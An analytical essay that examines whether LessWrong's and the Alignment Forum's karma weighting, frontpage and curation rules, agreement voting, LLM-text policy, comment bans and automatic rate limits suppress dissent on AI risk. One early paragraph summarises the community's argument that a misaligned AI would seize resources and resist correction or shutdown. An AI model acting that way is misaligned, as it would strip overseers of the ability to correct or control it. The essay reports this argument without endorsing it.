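# How karma, moderation and membership rules affect dissent on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

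## The two sites and what it would mean for them to filter dissent

LessWrong is a discussion website that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its users publish and comment on long posts about reasoning, decision-making and, increasingly, the risks of artificial intelligence. The AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a smaller sister site for research on alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. One team runs both sites. Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but only invited members can post to the Alignment Forum without review. Some critics say that votes, moderators and membership rules on these sites work against people who doubt the prevailing views, especially the view that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic.

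The charge matters because of who reads the sites. In a December 2025 fundraising post, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs both, claimed that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. He was asking for donations, so he had reason to overstate this influence. He also quoted a comment by Eli Rose, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy who reported no special attachment to LessWrong. Rose called the two sites the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas.

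### Where the sites came from and who runs them

LessWrong had a purpose connected with AI from the start. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky ran a mailing list around 2001 and grew frustrated with how its members reasoned. He tried to do AI safety research, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research required. In November 2006 he and Robin Hanson became the main writers of a group blog, Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the seed material for LessWrong, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his own. Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013, many core members then left for their own blogs and projects, and the site reached its low point in 2016–17. A full-time team relaunched it on new software in late 2017, according to the entry on LessWrong at the EA Forum, a discussion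 site of the effective altruism movement.

So the readership that votes today grew partly out of an audience that Yudkowsky gathered in the hope of finding AI safety researchers. Such an audience would probably lean towards his view of the danger from AI even if every moderator were fair.

LessWrong's ownership has changed over time. Yudkowsky created the site as the property of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit that he co-founded. LessWrong's FAQ, written in 2019 and updated in places since, names MIRI as the legal party to the privacy policy. The team that runs the site became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. Lightcone explained on the funding site Manifund that the team operated for years under the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, before Habryka set up a separate charity.

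The Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had built and run. According to the EA Forum's entry on the Alignment Forum, the older site began in about 2015, and its replacement launched in beta on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October. Raymond Arnold, one of the developers, said the old site was replaced because it was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join, and because the subject had outgrown agent foundations, the line of research the site was named for. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Arnold also wrote that a "semi-private forum" would best serve some of alignment researchers' needs.

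Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that users have one account for both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and that every post or comment on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong. A LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if someone with the power to promote it does so. Each site keeps its own karma, the net score that a text earns from votes. By 2021, according to the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ, the sites shared "a codebase and database", and an independent board with representatives of major alignment organisations oversaw major decisions about the Forum. A sceptical post can therefore do well on LessWrong and never reach a researcher who reads only the Alignment Forum.

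The operators do not claim to be neutral about AI risk. In the AI Alignment Forum's original FAQ of 2018, the developers wrote, "Our first priority is obviously to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned Artificial Intelligence". In 2025 Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast, and helped to launch MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the 2025 fundraising post, Habryka called the timelines in *AI 2027* too short and mentioned many other disagreements with it. Still, the people who write and enforce the rules hold a position in the dispute, which is a reason to look at how they apply those rules. Editors of specialist journals usually hold positions too, and holding one is not evidence of unfairness.

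### The prevailing view, and what counts as dissent from it

Most active users accept some version of the following argument. Companies will probably build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Training shapes how such a system behaves, but nobody can yet reliably check that it has also given the system goals that people would endorse. A system with almost any other goals would have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, because both would help it reach those goals. If it were capable enough, it would succeed, and humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future.

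Users disagree about how probable each step is. The AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ leaves room for this disagreement, saying that misaligned AI "may" pose the greatest risk civilisation has faced and that the difficulty of the problem is unknown or at least disputed. "AI pessimist" usually means someone who thinks catastrophe from misaligned AI is likely, and "AI optimist" someone who thinks it is unlikely or thinks alignment is tractable.

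Opinion outside the sites looks different. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave about a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The EA Forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* cites this figure. Field (2025) observes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that even experts are often sceptical of work on catastrophic risk. Online argument about it has begun to turn tribal, with people called "doomer" or "accelerationist". An opinion that counts as dissent on LessWrong may therefore be ordinary at a machine-learning conference. A sceptic coming from that setting may not know the arguments that regular users take for granted, and the regulars may have heard the newcomer's objection many times.

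People who complain about the treatment of dissent often conflate three kinds of it. The first is disagreement about AI risk itself, such as an argument that alignment is easier than the community believes or that the standard case for catastrophe rests on a mistake. The second is criticism of the community, its institutions or its leaders. The third is an unpopular opinion on an unrelated matter, such as party politics.

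A person can attack respected figures in the community while agreeing that AI is dangerous. Holly Elmore is the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. In a June 2026 interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she attacked Yudkowsky, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and a string of people who work at AI companies. If LessWrong users voted her down for that, the votes would reflect their tolerance for attacks on respected figures, not for AI optimists. Votes on a polite optimist who has no quarrel with anyone in the community would be a better test of their tolerance for optimism.

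LessWrong's written rules also treat the three differently. Moderators sort posts into the frontpage, the main list readers see by default, and "personal blogposts", which appear on that list only for readers who ask for them. The team's FAQ puts discussions about the community in the personal category, along with divisive topics, which the team says it generally keeps off the frontpage. As written, the rule covers praise of the community as well as criticism, but critics have more need to reach readers who weren't looking for their posts. A technical argument that alignment will be easy is on topic for the frontpage, provided it meets the general requirement that posts there try to explain and not to persuade. Moderators have to judge that case by case, and an argument against what readers already believe can easily strike them as persuasion.

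### How a forum can filter

The mildest way to filter dissent is to make it harder to find. LessWrong's main list balances recency against karma, so a post with more upvotes stays near the top for longer. Moderators also curate about three posts a week, and the site emails these to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. A post with few upvotes and no curation stays online, but few people will read it. Downvotes can have this effect without any hostility. The team asks users to upvote when they want "to see more of this" and to downvote when they want to see less, and a reader may want to see less of a position because he thinks it is wrong.

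A forum can also limit who may write and how often. LessWrong's moderators can reject posts and comments from new users, ban people, and limit how often someone may post. Software automatically applies such rate limits to heavily downvoted users. Authors with enough karma can delete comments under their own posts and bar particular users from commenting there. On the Alignment Forum, non-members must wait for someone to review their submissions.

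The remaining way to filter dissent is discouragement, where a person decides not to write at all. The LessWrong team warns in the FAQ that new users may find that they are "quickly downvoted". It adds that this does not make them unwelcome, that they have probably broken a norm or ignored knowledge the site expects, and that they should read more before trying again. Some will do that, but others will conclude that the site has no room for their view and go elsewhere.

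These mechanisms reinforce one another. If readers downvote an AI optimist's critique, fewer people see it, so fewer sympathetic readers can vote it back up. If his comments defending it are downvoted too, the software may limit how often he can reply, which makes him look as if he has abandoned the argument. After a few rounds he may stop writing, even though no moderator has made a decision about his opinions.

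They also leave different evidence. A downvoted post shows its score publicly. Bans and deletions leave a public record, and LessWrong displays rejected posts in a separate section. An essay that someone chose not to write leaves no record, so the effect that may matter most is also the hardest to measure.

### Why a score does not settle the matter

Every forum with standards does some filtering, and these two say so openly. The Alignment Forum's team writes that it vets members and submissions heavily. The serious charge is the narrower one that the sites show stance bias, meaning that a text gets worse votes or treatment than an equally good text on the other side because of the position it takes.

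A low score does not show that a site filters dissent, because the text may simply be bad. Many critiques of AI risk misstate the argument they attack, and readers who know the argument will notice. But readers' judgement cannot settle whether a text is bad, because that judgement is what is in dispute. Readers who already think a conclusion is false will look harder for a flaw in the argument, usually find one, and downvote for what they sincerely take to be poor reasoning. They may overlook an equally serious flaw in a post whose conclusion they like.

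Karma mixes these things together even where nobody is arguing about AI. In November 2025 Lightcone hosted Inkhaven, a residency at which 41 writers published a blog post every day. Their posts on LessWrong averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for everyone else's that month, and Habryka took the gap as evidence that the residents' posts were better on average. They may have been, but the residents may also have read and upvoted one another after working side by side, and the averages alone don't show how much each explanation contributes. Anyone who infers bias from a gap between optimists' and pessimists' scores faces the same difficulty.

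A high score for a critique doesn't show that the sites don't filter dissent, either. Its author may be famous, and readers will consider an argument from a well-known researcher that they would ignore from a stranger. Some may also upvote a critic partly because they like to think of their community as open to criticism. And we can only count posts by critics who kept writing, which leaves out any who gave up.

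This last problem can hide a penalty completely, as an invented example shows. Five posts by pessimists earn 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 karma, an average of 50. Five equally good posts by optimists would each earn 30 points less because of their stance: −20, 0, 20, 40 and 60. The pessimists are regulars who publish regardless of the karma they expect, while the optimists are outsiders who publish only if they expect at least 40. Only the last two optimist posts appear, and they also average 50. A comparison of the published posts would show no gap, although every optimist faced a 30-point penalty and three of the five did not post.

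### What each kind of evidence can show

Written rules show who can hide, refuse or delete content and on what stated grounds, but not how often anyone uses these powers or against whom. Counts of refusals can also mislead. Habryka reports that new content more than tripled in 2025 and that much of it broke the site's policy on AI-generated text, so a rise in rejected posts that year mostly reflects machine-written submissions.

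The reception of individual critiques can refute sweeping claims. For example, one well-received critique of the case for AI doom shows that LessWrong does not bury all such critiques. But it doesn't show how critics are usually received, and people on both sides tend to remember the cases that suit them.

Almost all the evidence that dissenters were discouraged comes from their complaints, since only the person who gave up can say why. People who complain have an obvious interest in blaming a poor reception on their opinions rather than their writing, so counting complaints could overstate the problem. It could also understate the problem, because people who leave quietly don't complain.

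Voting data allow comparisons across hundreds or thousands of texts, which single cases do not. The analyst has to decide which texts count as dissenting, which is contestable, and then find a measure of quality that does not come from the same voters. Without that measure, a gap in votes shows only that voters received dissenting texts differently, not whether quality explains the difference.

Experiments give the best evidence of cause and effect because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. If randomly assigned early votes change how later readers vote, differences in comment quality cannot explain the effect. Whether the result holds on LessWrong depends on how closely its users resemble the people in the experiment. Stance is harder to vary, because reversing the conclusion of an essay on AI risk also means changing its argument, so the two versions may differ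 in quality. Researchers can more easily keep the text fixed and change what surrounds it, such as the score or the author's name.

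## How votes decide what readers see

A new post on LessWrong starts with few readers and can gain many more in several steps, according to Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team. Moderators promote a post to the frontpage if it fits the guidelines, which makes it visible to more users. They may then curate it, which shows it to "a lot more users". Between those steps, votes mostly determine which posts readers see, and some people's votes count for much more than others'.

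### From personal blogpost to frontpage

Moderators screen newcomers' first posts, but other users can publish on almost any topic without approval. Moderators then review each new post and class it as spam, a personal blogpost or a frontpage post. They promote a post only if its author has allowed promotion. Readers can find personal blogposts on the author's profile, in the archive or by ticking a box on the homepage.

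According to LessWrong's FAQ, frontpage posts must be on topic, try to explain, and not be about recent events. The last rule excludes many posts, and not only from critics. A moderator has defended keeping Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletters off the frontpage, while worrying that the personal category makes them too easy to miss. Mowshowitz is well known for taking the risk of AI catastrophe seriously, so in this case the pessimists' side loses some readers because of the rule.

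Criticism of the community can also be kept off the frontpage because of its topic. In *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction*, a moderator explained moving a post back off the frontpage. The post made an observation about the community, offered a model of what was going on and suggested a solution. The moderator stressed that the decision was not about quality, and compared the frontpage to a physics journal, which would get worse if it also carried internal and political disputes. The author could present the general model in a frontpage post and apply it to the community in a separate personal blogpost.

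That advice is a reasonable way to keep quarrels off the main list, but a critic who followed it would show the theory to everyone and the criticism to far fewer people.

The rule that keeps complaints about powerful organisations off the frontpage also keeps off those organisations' announcements, and one moderator has defended it for reasons that favour dissenters. The moderator argued that comments by staff of MIRI, Lightcone and similar organisations sometimes seem to gain momentum purely because of who wrote them, and that putting organisations' news on the frontpage would tie the site more closely to them.

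### Ranking by karma and age

Once a post is on the frontpage, karma and age decide its position. The LessWrong team says that the list uses the same formula as Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. In the form that people usually quote, the formula is

score = (p − 1) / (t + 2)^1.8

where p is the number of points a post has and t is its age in hours. LessWrong uses karma for the points and may use a different exponent.

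Suppose a post has 41 points after ten hours. Its score is 40 divided by 12^1.8, or about 0.46. If two readers' downvotes then remove 20 points in total, the score halves, and the post drops to where it would otherwise have been five or six hours later. With a smaller exponent, posts would sink more slowly, and the same two votes would set this one back by even more hours. A post with 200 points would lose only about a tenth of its score. So downvotes do the most damage to a post that is new or has few points.

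Users can also change the ranking by telling the site to add or subtract karma for posts with particular tags. By default, the site boosts posts on rationality and "world modeling". The team added these boosts when posts about AI seemed likely to crowd out everything else. The boosts put arguments for and against AI doom at the same disadvantage.

In June 2024 the team made a bigger change for logged-in users, announced in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. Half of the default list still depends on karma and age. A recommendation engine picks the other half for each reader from more than ten years of posts, based on what that reader has clicked on, scrolled through and voted on. The team thought it very unlikely that the most important posts for a new user had all appeared in the past week or two.

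In a randomised test, the first version of the engine raised the share of recommendations that readers clicked on by 20–30%, but the team found it did this by showing people the most clickbait-like posts. Votes didn't help correct this, because voting was rare and people upvoted clickbait at least as readily as other posts. The team then made the engine rotate its choices and take half of them from posts more than a year old, and accepted that readers clicked less.

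The recommendation engine can now show readers who like critiques an old one that dropped out of view on its first day. But a reader who mostly clicks on pessimists' posts will presumably get more of them. It would be hard to find out how often that happens, because an outside company supplies the engine and the team doesn't know exactly how it works.

The team acknowledged another drawback of personal lists when it began the experiment, in *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)*. Readers would lose some of the feeling that they had all read the same posts that day, and discussion might spread thinly over many posts. A critic who wants the community to answer an argument needs many people to read it at about the same time.

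The latest change is a scrolling feed, which a team member who writes as Ruby announced on 28 May 2025 in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*. It mixes posts, comment threads, short notes called quick takes and pages from the site's wiki. After the beta test, the team gave the feed to everyone in place of Recent Discussion, a list of the newest comments on any post. Recent Discussion included comments on personal blogposts and ordered everything by time, so a reply to an unpopular post put it back in front of readers whatever its karma, though moderators could hide heated threads. Whether this still happens depends on the feed's settings.

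Ruby promised to tell users how the feed chose its contents and to let them change the mix, but conceded that very few users ever adjust settings. Several users still disliked the change. One had valued the old list because its comments were diverse and he knew he wasn't missing anything. Another wanted every recent comment in order, with no recommendations. Ruby suggested an alternative view limited to people the reader follows, which removes the algorithm but is unlikely to show readers many people they disagree with.

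The team also chooses what the feed draws from. Ruby listed wiki pages from Arbital, a site that Yudkowsky helped to found, among the long reading that the feed recommends. Yudkowsky wrote much of Arbital's material on alignment. The team imported Arbital's content in February 2025, according to LessWrong's *Site Meta*, a dated list of announcements about the site. New readers may well find these pages useful, but they are in the feed because of an editorial decision, not a vote.

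### Curation and the Annual Review

Moderators alone decide which posts to curate, choosing those that seem to them "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". These criteria are broad enough that moderators could promote a good critique that voters had neglected, or pass over one that voters liked. They pick only from frontpage posts, so a post that a moderator classes as personal also loses its chance of curation. Typically more than half of the subscribers to the curation email open it, which meant more than 15,000 people per email in early 2025.

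In the Annual Review, users review and discuss posts from an earlier year, then vote on them. The review of 2023's posts began in December 2024, after readers had had at least eleven months to see how the arguments held up. After one of the first reviews, the team published the 40 highest-ranked posts as a set of books. A team member explained that people chase short-term rewards such as karma, and that the Review was meant to reward work that lasts. Its results do not simply follow the posts' original karma.

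For the first Review, which covered posts from 2018, the team rejected ordinary karma voting because it did not let people express big enough differences between posts. In December 2019 the team adopted quadratic voting instead. Each voter gets a fixed number of points, and the points needed to back a post rise with the square of the number of votes given to it. Ten votes for one post use as many points as single votes for a hundred posts, so voters have to decide what they care about most.

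The Review ought to help a dissenting post that later proved right. The team has also asked for criticism during the Review, and in January 2020 Arnold published an appeal titled "Please Critique Things for the Review!" But the original plan let only users with at least 1,000 karma vote, and they had earned that karma from the community whose judgement the Review was supposed to correct.

### How much each vote counts

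Readers cast a normal vote with one click and a strong vote by holding the button down. The team introduced strong votes in June 2018 and cut the maximum weight of a normal vote from 3 points to 2 in February 2020. A page by the developer jimrandomh and others gives these weights, which were in force in April 2025:

| Voter's karma (at least) | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
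| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Vote weight rises much more slowly than karma. A strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma counts only five times as much as one from a user with 50, who has 500 times less karma. Newcomers can gain voting power quickly at first. A user with 50 karma whose post earns 200 more goes from a strong vote of 2 points to one of 4. Very few users are near the top of the table. In 2023, a user who checked the site's code put Yudkowsky's strong vote at 13 points.

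Suppose ten readers with 50 karma each like a post and two readers with 25,000 karma each dislike it. If all twelve vote strongly, the ten add 2 points each and the two subtract 10 each, so the votes cancel even though five-sixths of the voters liked the post. If all twelve vote normally, the ten add 1 point each and the two subtract 2 each, so the post gains 6 points. The gap in influence between old and new users therefore depends mostly on how often people use strong votes.

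Some users with the heaviest votes say they use strong votes sparingly. One, whose strong vote is worth 10 points, said that most comments score between 0 and 10, so a vote that size felt too big to use on them except rarely. Another said he had given fewer strong votes as his weight grew. A sceptic replied that this restraint could collapse, because people who suspect others of voting strongly on everything they like have a reason to do the same. He thought this would happen on controversial topics. Neither side gave figures on how often high-karma users vote strongly.

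Authors' own votes count too. As of *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), posts started with a strong upvote from their author and comments with a normal one. Under the April 2025 vote weights, a newcomer's post would start at 1 point and a post by someone with 25,000 karma at 10. Comments had also started with a strong upvote, until a user complained that a typical comment's score reflected who wrote it more than what anyone else thought of it.

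Vote weights pull a post's score towards what high-karma users think of it, whatever their opinions are. The weights hurt AI optimists only if high-karma users like optimistic posts less than other readers do, or are more willing to strongly downvote them.

### Whether karma should add weight

The team's basic argument for weighting is that people who have earned the community's respect should have more influence than people who have just signed up. One of the developers argued that on most sites, whoever turns up when something becomes popular dominates the vote, and that the top posts on a Reddit forum often have little to do with its subject. Weighting keeps visitors drawn by one popular post from dominating the vote.

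Weighting votes by karma also makes cheating harder. Someone who opens fake accounts ("sockpuppets") gets 1 point from each, so they need ten to match one strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma. This argument has limits, because the rules already forbid sockpuppets and mass voting, and moderators can take away a user's votes and reverse those already cast. A much flatter scale could also stop fake accounts, for instance one that gave everyone with 100 karma the same vote.

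A user called Czynski made the fullest case against weighting in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed", 2021). Czynski argues that people already tend to believe well-known members because of their status, and that weighted voting extends this influence from what these members write to whatever they upvote. Their favourites then fill the frontpage and the top of the comments, and readers come to assume that everyone knows the big names are right. Hiding the scores doesn't help a reader much, because he still knows that others can see them.

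Czynski suggested several remedies. The mildest was to keep displaying weighted scores but sort posts and comments by one vote per person. Another was to stop counting karma from comments towards a user's voting weight. The most drastic was to end voting on comments, stop weighting votes on posts, and show comments in random order or sorted by how much discussion they had started.

A member of the site's team answered, "I don't want most people on the internet to have an equal vote here". He pointed to people who had arrived unknown, written excellent posts and gone on to shape the site, including Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Alex Turner (TurnTrout). Turner went on to dispute several standard arguments for AI catastrophe, so someone who doubts the prevailing view can have a heavy vote. But he earned much of his karma before that, for work that pessimists welcomed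 on why AI systems would tend to seek power.

Other replies challenged the evidence. Czynski thought that almost nothing of value had appeared on the site in five years. One commenter answered that even if the posts were poor, the voting might not be to blame, and the vote weights might be keeping real junk out of sight. The commenter said that to prove harm, Czynski would need to show that high-karma users have worse judgement than others, or that good outside work loses to worse work by insiders. Another commenter asked for a few good posts by little-known users with strangely low scores, but Czynski didn't supply any in that discussion.

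The user who believed he had first proposed weighted voting on LessWrong partly agreed with Czynski. He called the problem a big downside, though not necessarily one that outweighed the benefits, and was embarrassed not to have foreseen it. He said that if he were starting a forum now, he would try having no votes and requiring new members to apply. Someone replied that he would never have joined a site that made him apply. An application process would also let whoever read the applications keep dissenters out more directly than any vote could.

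I think the worry about dissent is stronger than Czynski's general complaint.

High-karma users could judge most writing well and still share a view of AI risk that makes them undervalue one kind of post. Users earn karma by writing a lot that existing users like, and the people who write most are often the most committed to a community's ideas. Their opinions would reach the frontpage more often than other people's even if every vote counted the same. Giving high-karma users heavier votes adds to that advantage. The size of the effect depends on how differently they vote from everyone else, which the table of weights doesn't measure.

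### Agreement voting

LessWrong normally shows the highest-scoring comments under a post first, so an objection that readers downvote ends up at the bottom of the page. As one user complained to the team, early comments keep collecting votes from everyone who arrives later, while a good reply written after the main rush may get hardly any readers.

Many people also vote comments up or down according to whether they agree with them. Users had suggested separating agreement from approval well before the team did so. After trials on more than 15 threads, Pace announced on 24 June 2022 that all new comment threads would have a second vote for agreement or disagreement. This vote does not affect the comment's position on the page or its author's karma. The team hoped the change would let readers reward a good comment that many of them thought mistaken.

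Some users wanted the second vote to be about whether a comment was true or false. One long-standing user argued that "agree" and "disagree" invite people to show whether they see the writer as one of them. He expected permanent negative scores on his comments to mark him, in his own eyes and everyone else's, as someone who didn't belong. He wrote that the scores he got in that discussion made him want to stop commenting, which ordinary downvotes did not. A developer replied that he read "agree" as "true, as far as I can tell" and saw little difference between the labels.

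Another user pointed out that a reader may be unable to repeat a statement truthfully yet have no reason to call it false. This happens when somebody writes "I see a parrot" and the reader sees no parrot, or when a comment reports the writer's own impressions or probabilities. The objection about belonging matters more for dissent, because a feature designed to protect unpopular comments might discourage the people who write them.

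Other users objected that agreement should affect the ranking. One wanted to recommend a comment more if he thought it was right, all else equal. A defender of the new system replied that this would fill the top of each discussion with comments that match what readers already believe, whereas a separate agreement vote could let thoughtful arguments for positions most people reject rise. He accepted that when someone has asked a factual question, readers just want to see the right answer. One proposal was to let each post's author decide how much agreement should count.

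A simpler doubt was whether the new vote would change anyone's behaviour. Agreement votes don't affect what people see, so a user who wants his side's comments at the top still has a reason to use the karma vote. Another user expected the two scores to move together on most comments and diverge only in a few kinds of case, such as very well-stated arguments that people disagree with. The feature was meant to help those comments, so it could matter for dissent even if he was right. A third user wanted a way to search for comments with high karma and strong disagreement, since readers had probably upvoted these for their arguments and not their conclusions.

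Karma adds weight to agreement votes too. Someone noticed a comment that had reached −10 on agreement from a single vote. A reader who sees only the total could easily think many people disagreed.

Posts still don't have a separate agreement vote. The team's FAQ describes agreement voting for comments only, and users were already asking in 2022 why posts didn't have it. Most long critiques of the case for AI doom are posts, so a reader who finds one well argued but wrong has to express both judgements in a single vote, which helps determine how long the critique stays near the top of the list.

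## How moderators and automatic limits restrict who can write

LessWrong automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can write. Moderators can also restrict people without waiting for any votes.

### New users and the higher bar for AI

Moderators screen newcomers' first posts and comments. They also keep reviewing a smaller number of people who have written before, according to a footnote in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026).

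The review became stricter in April 2023, when an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* and other AI news brought a wave of new users. For a while, moderators checked every comment from a newcomer until the newcomer had written at least one that seemed reasonable. Raymond Arnold, the developer who announced the Alignment Forum, posts as Raemon. In *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (Raemon, 2023), he told newcomers that the team held them to particularly high standards if they came to talk about AI. He advised those who got downvotes to ask questions in an open thread about AI instead. The moderators set the higher standards because they were getting far more writing about AI than about anything else.

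The bar depends on the topic, so it applies equally to people who expect catastrophe and people who doubt it, but doubters probably find it harder to meet. Arnold's list of faults that earn downvotes includes repeating points already discussed and failing to answer the standard rebuttals. Unlike a newcomer who agrees with most users, one who disagrees may have to answer years of rebuttals before a moderator thinks his post adds anything. A machine-learning researcher who arrives with an objection may also not want to rephrase it as a beginner's question.

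In May 2023 the team opened a public section of rejected posts and comments, which lets outsiders check what moderators turn away. At least one newcomer said he preferred a rejection to a string of downvotes and irritated replies.

### Text written with language models

The team issued *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* in March 2025. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) People who used AI to help them write were supposed to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand, and avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". They could put AI-written text in a collapsible section if they labelled it.

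By early 2026 the team had concluded that the clause about style amounted to a ban. It also admitted that moderators had enforced the clause "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". The new policy requires authors to put machine-written text in visibly marked blocks, including text that a model drafted and a person revised, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. Authors don't have to mark light edits, code, or facts and arguments that they found with a model's help. Software now automatically rejects posts that a detector scores above a threshold, even posts by approved users. The team lowered the threshold at the same time.

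The team argues that readers want to know what the person behind a text thinks. Suppose a reader asks an author why he is so sure of a claim, and the author rereads it and finds that he isn't sure and that the language model added it. He has unintentionally misinformed his readers about his own beliefs.

Neel Nanda, a well-known author who researches the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rule would force him to label several of his popular posts, which he had dictated and then had a model clean up. Moderators quickly replied that those posts were fine and that the detector had scored all of them at zero. The team says others can ask for the same check before they publish.

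None of this depends on what a post concludes. But under the old, uneven enforcement, a regular could have published a machine-polished essay that would have been rejected if a stranger had submitted it, and a stranger is more likely to disagree with the regulars. The 2026 version, as written, treats both alike. The detector's mistakes remain. One newcomer complained in an open letter to the site that the team was willing to lose some of the best innocent writers to catch the guilty. Another user, arguing for a softer rule, counted about 12 rejections that moderators had made by hand on these grounds in six months, against 507 posts published in one month. Software had made nearly all the other rejections, and his count did not measure how often it was wrong.

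### Authors' control over comments

Since February 2018, authors have been able to delete comments on their own posts and bar users from commenting there. Arnold has defended this power by arguing that people won't write unless the site is fun to use. He also argued that some users are unbearable to certain authors but harmless to everyone else, so banning them from the whole site would be excessive. An author has no duty to give a critic access to his readers, and the critic can write his own post.

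That last point understates what the critic loses, because a post high on the frontpage may have thousands of readers, while a reply published separately starts with almost none. An author who argues that AI will kill everyone can bar his most persistent opponent, and readers won't know from the comments who is missing. Arnold accepted that this power hinders criticism somewhat but thought authors' motivation mattered more.

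Arnold was more worried about posts that try to change how everyone on the site behaves. In 2023 the writer Duncan Sabien published a guide to the basics of rational discussion while blocking a user who often argues about such norms. Sabien followed it with *Killing Socrates*, which Arnold read as a thinly veiled attack on Said Achmiz, another user Sabien had blocked. Arnold called this sketchy and leaned towards a rule that posts of this kind must let everyone comment, though he did not suggest the same for influential posts about AI.

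The argument resumed in July 2025, after another author barred Achmiz. Wei Dai, a long-standing member, argued that authors should not have this power at all, and the resulting discussion was about 61,000 words long.

### The automatic rate limits

Arnold announced the automatic limits on 23 June 2023. He said that moderators were spending about 20 minutes a day on writing by new or downvoted users, and that deciding each time whether to act was tiring. The software uses four numbers for each user:

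- total karma, which is the sum of everyone's votes on everything the user has written;
- recent karma, which is the karma of the user's last 20 posts and comments, leaving out his own votes for them;
- last month's karma, which counts only those of the 20 that he published in the past 30 days;
- the number of different people who have downvoted his recent writing.

New users, and anyone else with less than 5 total karma, can write up to three comments a day and two posts a week. Someone whose total falls to −1 or below can write up to one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Arnold compared this second limit to a spam filter. He expected it to occasionally be unfair to people posting in good faith, and apologised to them in advance.

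The remaining limits tighten as recent karma falls. These are the thresholds in the newest copy of *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, from August 2026, which Arnold dates to January 2025:

| Limit | Recent karma, at most | Different downvoters, at least | Total karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 comments a day | 1 | none required | under 2,000 |
| 1 comment an hour | −1 | 3 | any |
| 1 comment a day | −5 | 4 | no condition listed |
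| 1 comment every 3 days | −15 | 4 | 500 or less |
| 1 comment a week | −30, last month only | 5 | −1 or less |
| 1 post a week | −15 | 4 | no condition listed |
| 1 post every 2 weeks | −30 | 5 | −1 or less |
| 1 post every 3 weeks | −45 | 5 | −1 or less |
| 1 post every 4 weeks | −60 | 5 | −1 or less |

A single unpopular post can also trigger a limit. If four people have downvoted it and its score is −15, its author can publish only one post a week. With five downvoters and a score of −45, the limit is one post every three weeks. Most of the comment limits don't apply when users comment on their own posts, and any author can switch them off for everyone who comments on that author's posts.

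In an edit above the thresholds, Arnold says the team has changed the escalating limits "to only apply to users with negative karma". This cannot be true of the whole table, because the cut-offs at 500 and 2,000 karma would then do nothing, and Arnold says the hourly limit applies even to people with more than 2,000. The edit does fit the four limits that require a total of −1 or less. Those are the harshest limits on comments and posts, and the edit's stated purpose was to phase out people whom the site had collectively judged to be a net negative. Probably only these four require negative karma, and the others can affect people in good standing. About a year after the January 2025 date, a user who had run into a limit found that the site's moderation page listed the first row of the table as the cause, with no mention of negative karma.

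### One user's path through the limits

A hypothetical user who doubts the case for AI doom writes 30 comments in his first few months, and other people's votes leave each at 2. He has 60 total karma, 40 recent karma, and no limits on his writing. More than a month later, he argues with several regulars under a popular post, and at least five people downvote him.

His first three comments in the argument score −5, −8 and −10. Nothing happens, because 17 older comments still hold his recent karma at 11. The next five go like this:

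| Comment | Score | Recent karma | Total karma | Limit that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | −11 | −2 | 26 | 1 comment an hour, 3 a day |
| 5th | −6 | −10 | 20 | 1 comment a day |
| 6th | −8 | −20 | 12 | 1 comment every 3 days, 1 post a week |
| 7th | −10 | −32 | 2 | the same |
| 8th | −4 | −38 | −2 | 1 comment a week, 1 post every 2 weeks |

All this can happen in just over a week. If the edit did apply to every escalating limit, he would have noticed nothing until the seventh comment, which would have put him back on the newcomers' allowance.

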